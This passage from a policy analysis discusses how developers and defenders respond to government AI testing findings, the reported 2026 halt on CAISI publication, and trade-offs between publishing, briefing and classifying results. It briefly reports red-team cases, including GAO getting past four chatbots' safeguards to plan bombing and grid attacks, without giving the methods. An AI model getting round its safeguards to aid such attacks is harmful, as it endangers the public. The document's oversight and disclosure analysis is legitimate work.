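A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the finding. By that standard, companies failed to respond to 86% of the significant-risk findings. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse results in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

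The 86% measures how often companies left no public trace of acting, so it may include risks they addressed quietly. A developer might repair a safeguard without mentioning who found the weakness, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to it. The sample also includes only published reports, so it omits weaknesses that AISI or CAISI reported to developers only in private. Developers may fix those more often, since private testing usually involves regular contact with the company's engineers. Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have left 77 significant risks unaddressed, more than two in five.

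OpenAI came close to that standard with GPT-5.5. It credited AISI with finding a way round the safeguards and then changed them, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. A Belfer Center paper recommends formal arrangements for verification and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. An aviation regulator, for instance, wouldn't normally close a case just because the manufacturer said it had fixed the part.

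Companies sometimes act on their own tests. According to The Next Web, OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August over cyber risk, and Axios called this possibly the first time a leading laboratory had held back one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI had also tightened controls in June as its models approached its highest risk level for biology. The Next Web doubted that such restraint would survive commercial pressure, and noted that in February Anthropic had withdrawn a similar pledge to pause.

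### What did defenders do?

No comparable study of cyber agencies, health bodies or operators seems to exist. In its review of 2025, AISI wrote that it had run several exercises and briefings with national security partners and across government to help teams plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. The review gives no outcomes. Figueiredo reported in June that financial regulators were asking for more information about frontier AI, which shows they were paying attention but not that they had acted to protect banks.

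The British government's code pilot came closer to measuring whether people act on warnings, but its teams were fixing flaws they had found in their own code rather than responding to a warning about what a newly tested model could do.

A useful study would need the date each organisation received the warning and a measure of its defences before and after. The NCSC could collect some of this without asking anyone, because it can see from outside which systems are connected to the internet. Suppose a sector has 1,000 exposed systems that are too old to patch. It removes 20 in the four weeks before the warning and 80 in the four weeks after, so the warning may account for about 60 of the removals.

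The warning may also account for none of the disconnections. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was in the news that same week and could have frightened organisations into acting. Researchers would want a comparison group that hadn't received the warning, which is hard to find when the advice is public. They could compare members of the NCSC's Early Warning service with similar organisations outside it, but members probably take security more seriously to begin with. The comparison would be better if the NCSC briefed sectors privately on different dates, because researchers could then see whether water companies that had been briefed began disconnecting systems before electricity companies that hadn't.

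A survey would be cheaper but would give weaker evidence, because security managers know what answer they ought to give. "We reviewed our risk assessment" could describe a month's work or a ten-minute meeting. A survey could still show what a scan can't, such as whether the warning reached someone with the authority to switch a system off, and what stopped those who wanted to act.

Researchers would also have to check that the recommended measures work. In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI said it planned to test models on hardened ranges with active defenders. It could run the same attack on one network before and after applying each measure the NCSC recommends. If separating the administrators' accounts stopped the model in most runs and faster updates stopped it in few, a hospital with 33 days left would know which to do first.

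## Should results be published, briefed in confidence or classified?

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre published another one six weeks later, but nobody seems to have announced an end to the halt. The dispute is partly about who controls testing and partly about whether a finding that helps a hospital prepare also helps potential attackers. An institute can often avoid that second problem because the hospital and the attacker want different parts of the finding.

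### The June 2026 halt

According to The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to halt publication while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The Journal broke the story on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order. In the text that Hindustan Times carried, the sources mostly describe a struggle over control. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. Others were upset with him because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal didn't mention any published report that had helped an attacker.

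The White House neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions for *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The claim therefore rests on anonymous sources, though the White House could easily have denied it.

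OpenAI had called the week before for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI was supporting CAISI's testing, but not necessarily the publication of the results. It may prefer a civilian tester it knows to an intelligence agency that could slow its releases.

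Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for publication in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. But he praised the NSA's expertise and asked only that the White House allow publication "to the extent possible". The headline of his office's 30 June press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is firmer than the letter. An official could grant the letter's request and still classify every result on an American model.

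CAISI's next known assessment, written jointly with Britain's AISI, came out on 23 July and covered the Chinese model Kimi K3. The White House's early-access framework dates from 31 July, so CAISI probably published under an exception rather than because the government had finished carrying out the order. The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best American models, which they did not name. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the American group. In May, CAISI had given separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The institutes gave no reason for the change, which officials or the developers may have requested.

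On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in the story ABC News carried, that Congress had started asking about the missing reports in August. Its claim that the centre had stopped publishing altogether is too broad, given the GLM-5.3 entry and the October guidance. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. However, the centre seems to have published no new report on a named American model. It had published no full report on a partner's model since 2024, so the public lost less from the halt than the headlines implied. The main loss may be the American scores that used to appear in reports on Chinese models.

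### The case for secrecy

Publishing a result can show criminals which model to misuse, for example if an institute reports that one model is much better than its rivals at breaking into company networks. The usual reply is that criminals can find this out themselves. UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 partly with ExploitBench, a public test built on flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Anyone can download an open model such as GLM-5.2, run the same test, and get roughly the 24% score that the institutes reported.

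That reply works well for open models. It is weaker for closed ones, because the institutes tested the American models with some safeguards disabled, which most attackers can't do. It doesn't work at all for unreleased models.

An institute can instead publish the finding without the method. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did this in a report described in MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). In covert tests that spring, GAO's investigators tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They got past each platform's safeguards in under 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable. GAO left out the prompts and the methods of getting past the safeguards, and didn't show which platform produced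 which result.

Leaving details of the plans out of the public report protected the public but made the report harder to check. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. A power company could learn from the public version that popular chatbots had helped plan an attack on the grid, but it would also want to know which equipment the plan targeted. GAO could tell the company privately, but MeriTalk doesn't mention whether it did.

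Secrecy also protects what the government knows. Suppose the NSA tests whether a model can carry out a technique that a foreign intelligence service uses and believes is undetected. If the NSA published the score with a description of the task, that service would learn that the NSA knew about the technique and would change it. This is a good reason to classify the task, though the NSA could still announce that the model had passed a threshold. Published tasks also lose their value as tests, because developers may train on them. AISI avoided this problem in its Zero Energy report by describing the type of work involved. According to Help Net Security, the models drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. That description gives an attacker no instructions.

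The Pentagon made a broader argument in the summer of 2026, when its weapons-testing office withdrew all its public reports. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine such reports into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A dozen reports on AI models could be combined in the same way to show which defences fail most often.

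The comparison is limited because the people who can fix the weaknesses differ. Few people outside the military can fix a missile, so publishing its weaknesses mainly helps enemies and overseers. The weaknesses that AI models exploit in company networks, such as shared passwords, are common, and the people who can fix them work at thousands of separate organisations. The Pentagon case also gives reason to question officials' motives for secrecy, since they don't have to explain a classified result to critics. The department had already cut the office's staff by some 74%, and a critic from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, found it suspicious that the cuts came before a request for much more spending.

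The last worry is that developers will stop sharing new models if government reports reveal their trade secrets. The best evidence against this is that AISI published results on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by name in spring 2026, and OpenAI still gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra later that year. AISI's access to some American models came into doubt in September, but the reported cause was a White House request to the developers. However, AISI usually publishes only after a model is released, so its record doesn't show that developers would accept publication before a launch.

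Secret testing could also deter developers. Analysts told the Journal that companies might change their release plans if they feared national-security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

### The case for telling operators

Most people who run pumps, scanners and substations have no security clearance, and clearing more of them would help less than it seems. Suppose a power company's security chief has a clearance and reads a classified result at a government office. She can order her engineers to disconnect a system, but she can't tell them why. She also can't ask them whether the model's attack route would work on their equipment, though they are the people most likely to know.

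Publication makes results available to everyone, including small utilities that officials would not think to invite to a briefing. It also lets outsiders give a result less weight when the test was flawed. For example, AISI disclosed that a configuration error had given the models extra access on Zero Energy. A hospital that heard only "twelve successes in twelve attempts" in a briefing would overestimate what the result showed.

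The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison fits Budd's argument about businesses choosing a model, since a buyer can pick the safer car. But a hospital can't choose which model an attacker uses against it, so it needs to know how to protect itself.

A warning soon stops working if it doesn't tell people what to do differently. From 2002 to 2011 the US government published a colour-coded terrorism threat level, which never fell below yellow, the middle of its five levels. Most people couldn't do anything different on a yellow day, and officials eventually replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and carry an end date. A warning that "AI models are getting better at hacking" has the same problem as the yellow level. It has been true every month for years, and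 a water company that has heard it ten times has little reason to change its plans when it hears it again.

Specific warnings can fail as well. The NSA found a serious flaw in Windows and kept it secret, reportedly for more than five years, to use it for spying. Someone then stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used the same flaw to lock computers around the world. The British health service's IT body had sent hospitals alerts in March and April telling them to install the patch. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, later found that the attack had still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The health department had no formal way of checking whether hospitals had followed the alerts.

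Both sides can use this case. The secret got out, and defenders had two months to fix a flaw that the NSA had known about for years. But the hospitals also had a precise warning and a free fix, and many didn't act. Wider sharing seems to need follow-up, with someone asking each recipient what it has done about the warning.

### One finding, four methods

Suppose that on 1 February an institute tests an unreleased model on a simulated water company. In six runs out of ten, the model gets from the office network to the pump controls. It uses a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product in two of those runs, and passwords that staff had reused on both networks in the other four. The developer releases the model on 15 March. An open model matches it four to seven months later, between 15 July and 15 October.

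| Method | What a real water company would learn | When | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | That the product has a flaw, and how to patch it | When the patch is ready, perhaps by 2 May | That a model can get in without the flaw |
| Unclassified extract | "Stop sharing passwords between office and pumps" | When officials have cleared the wording | The evidence behind the advice |
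| ISAC briefing | The model's route and the name of the product | Within days, if the company is a member | Perhaps the model's name |
| Delayed publication | The model's name, its score and the general route | 15 March or later | Details that would help an attacker |

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the normal way to handle a software flaw. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and the two publish together. A deadline stops the vendor from stalling. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days, which in this example would run out on 2 May. In the US, the institute could send the report through Gold Eagle. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a security conference in August that Gold Eagle would allow AI-enabled reporting on a scale that older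 platforms hadn't needed to handle, CyberScoop reported.

Withholding details of a flaw until it is fixed already works for flaws that AI models find. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software and could get them fixed before anyone published them.

It can also work with many vendors at once. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. He and a small group of experts worked in secret for months, and the main vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to present the details in August and asked other experts not to speculate in public before then. Within 13 days the details were out, because other researchers had worked out the flaw from the little he had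 announced. An institute that removes the method from a finding should expect capable readers to reconstruct some of it.

The analogy with software fails when the finding is a general capability, because no vendor can patch it. After the vendor fixes the remote-access product, the model can still reach the pumps with shared passwords, as it did in four of the ten runs. It may also find another way in to replace the flaw it used in two runs. The AI developer can strengthen its own model's safeguards but has no control over the open model that arrives in the summer. The remedy is for thousands of water companies to change how they run their networks, and an institute can't wait for all of them to do so before it publishes.

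Waiting to publish a flaw makes publication safer, because more customers install the patch every week, but waiting to publish a capability uses up months in which defenders could prepare. If the institute copied the 90-day rule and published on 13 June, 90 days after the model's release, water companies would have between 32 and 124 days before an open model caught up. Publishing on the day of release would give them between 122 and 214 days.

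### Unclassified extracts

Intelligence agencies often have to warn people who aren't cleared to read their reports. One solution is the tearline, a line in a classified report below which the author restates the main point without the secret parts, so that an official can detach and share it. In 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific American targets, so sharing unclassified warnings is well established for cyberattacks.

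The electricity industry has a continuous version, a programme called CRISP. Power companies place sensors at the edge of their networks, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory analyses the traffic using classified intelligence. The sector's ISAC then sends the companies warnings they can read without a security clearance.

Officials could classify the model's name, the score and the simulated network, and release only one instruction about passwords to the water company. This would reveal almost nothing secret. But the company has heard this advice before, and the extract gives it no reason to treat the matter as more urgent than last year. Adding one sentence would help: "In a government test this year, an AI model reached pump controls this way in several attempts." The sentence names no product or developer, and an attacker could have guessed what it says.

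### Briefings through an ISAC

An ISAC briefing can contain more, because the institute knows who is listening. The institute could name the remote-access product to analysts at the water sector's ISAC before the patch exists, and they could tell members to disconnect it for a few weeks. The analysts could also tell the institute if most small utilities lack the connection between office and pumps that the model used, so that the warning can go first to the companies that have it.

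The ISAC could also ask each member to confirm within a week that it has disconnected the product or explain why it hasn't, something the British health department couldn't do in 2017. Even with a poor response, the government would know which utilities needed help.

This method misses the many small utilities that don't belong to an ISAC, which often have only a single part-time IT specialist. Each added recipient also makes a leak more likely. A leak would matter a lot for the unpatched flaw but very little for the advice about passwords, which the ISAC could send to non-members the same day.

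### Delayed publication

The simplest compromise is to withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest after a delay. GAO dated its report on the four chatbots 16 October and released it on 18 November, 33 days later. AISI has sometimes waited longer. Its July 2026 post on open models included results from internal tests it had run in 2025, too late for defenders to prepare for the models tested.

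A delay is easiest to defend when it has a stated end. Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details. An institute could do something similar for a capability, for example by announcing in February that it had a serious result on attacks against industrial systems and would publish it by 15 March. Water companies could then wait six weeks before deciding whether to buy new remote-access software. If the exact date would reveal a secret launch, the institute could name only the month.

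Institutes and developers could settle when to disclose results in the testing agreement, before anyone knows the score. A developer may resist a publication date once it has seen a bad score, and an institute that hopes to test the next model has a reason to give way. The agreement could say that the institute will publish the score on release day, whatever it is, and report specific flaws to the affected vendors at once. If the developer postpones the launch, the institute could still warn the water companies about the shared passwords without mentioning the model.
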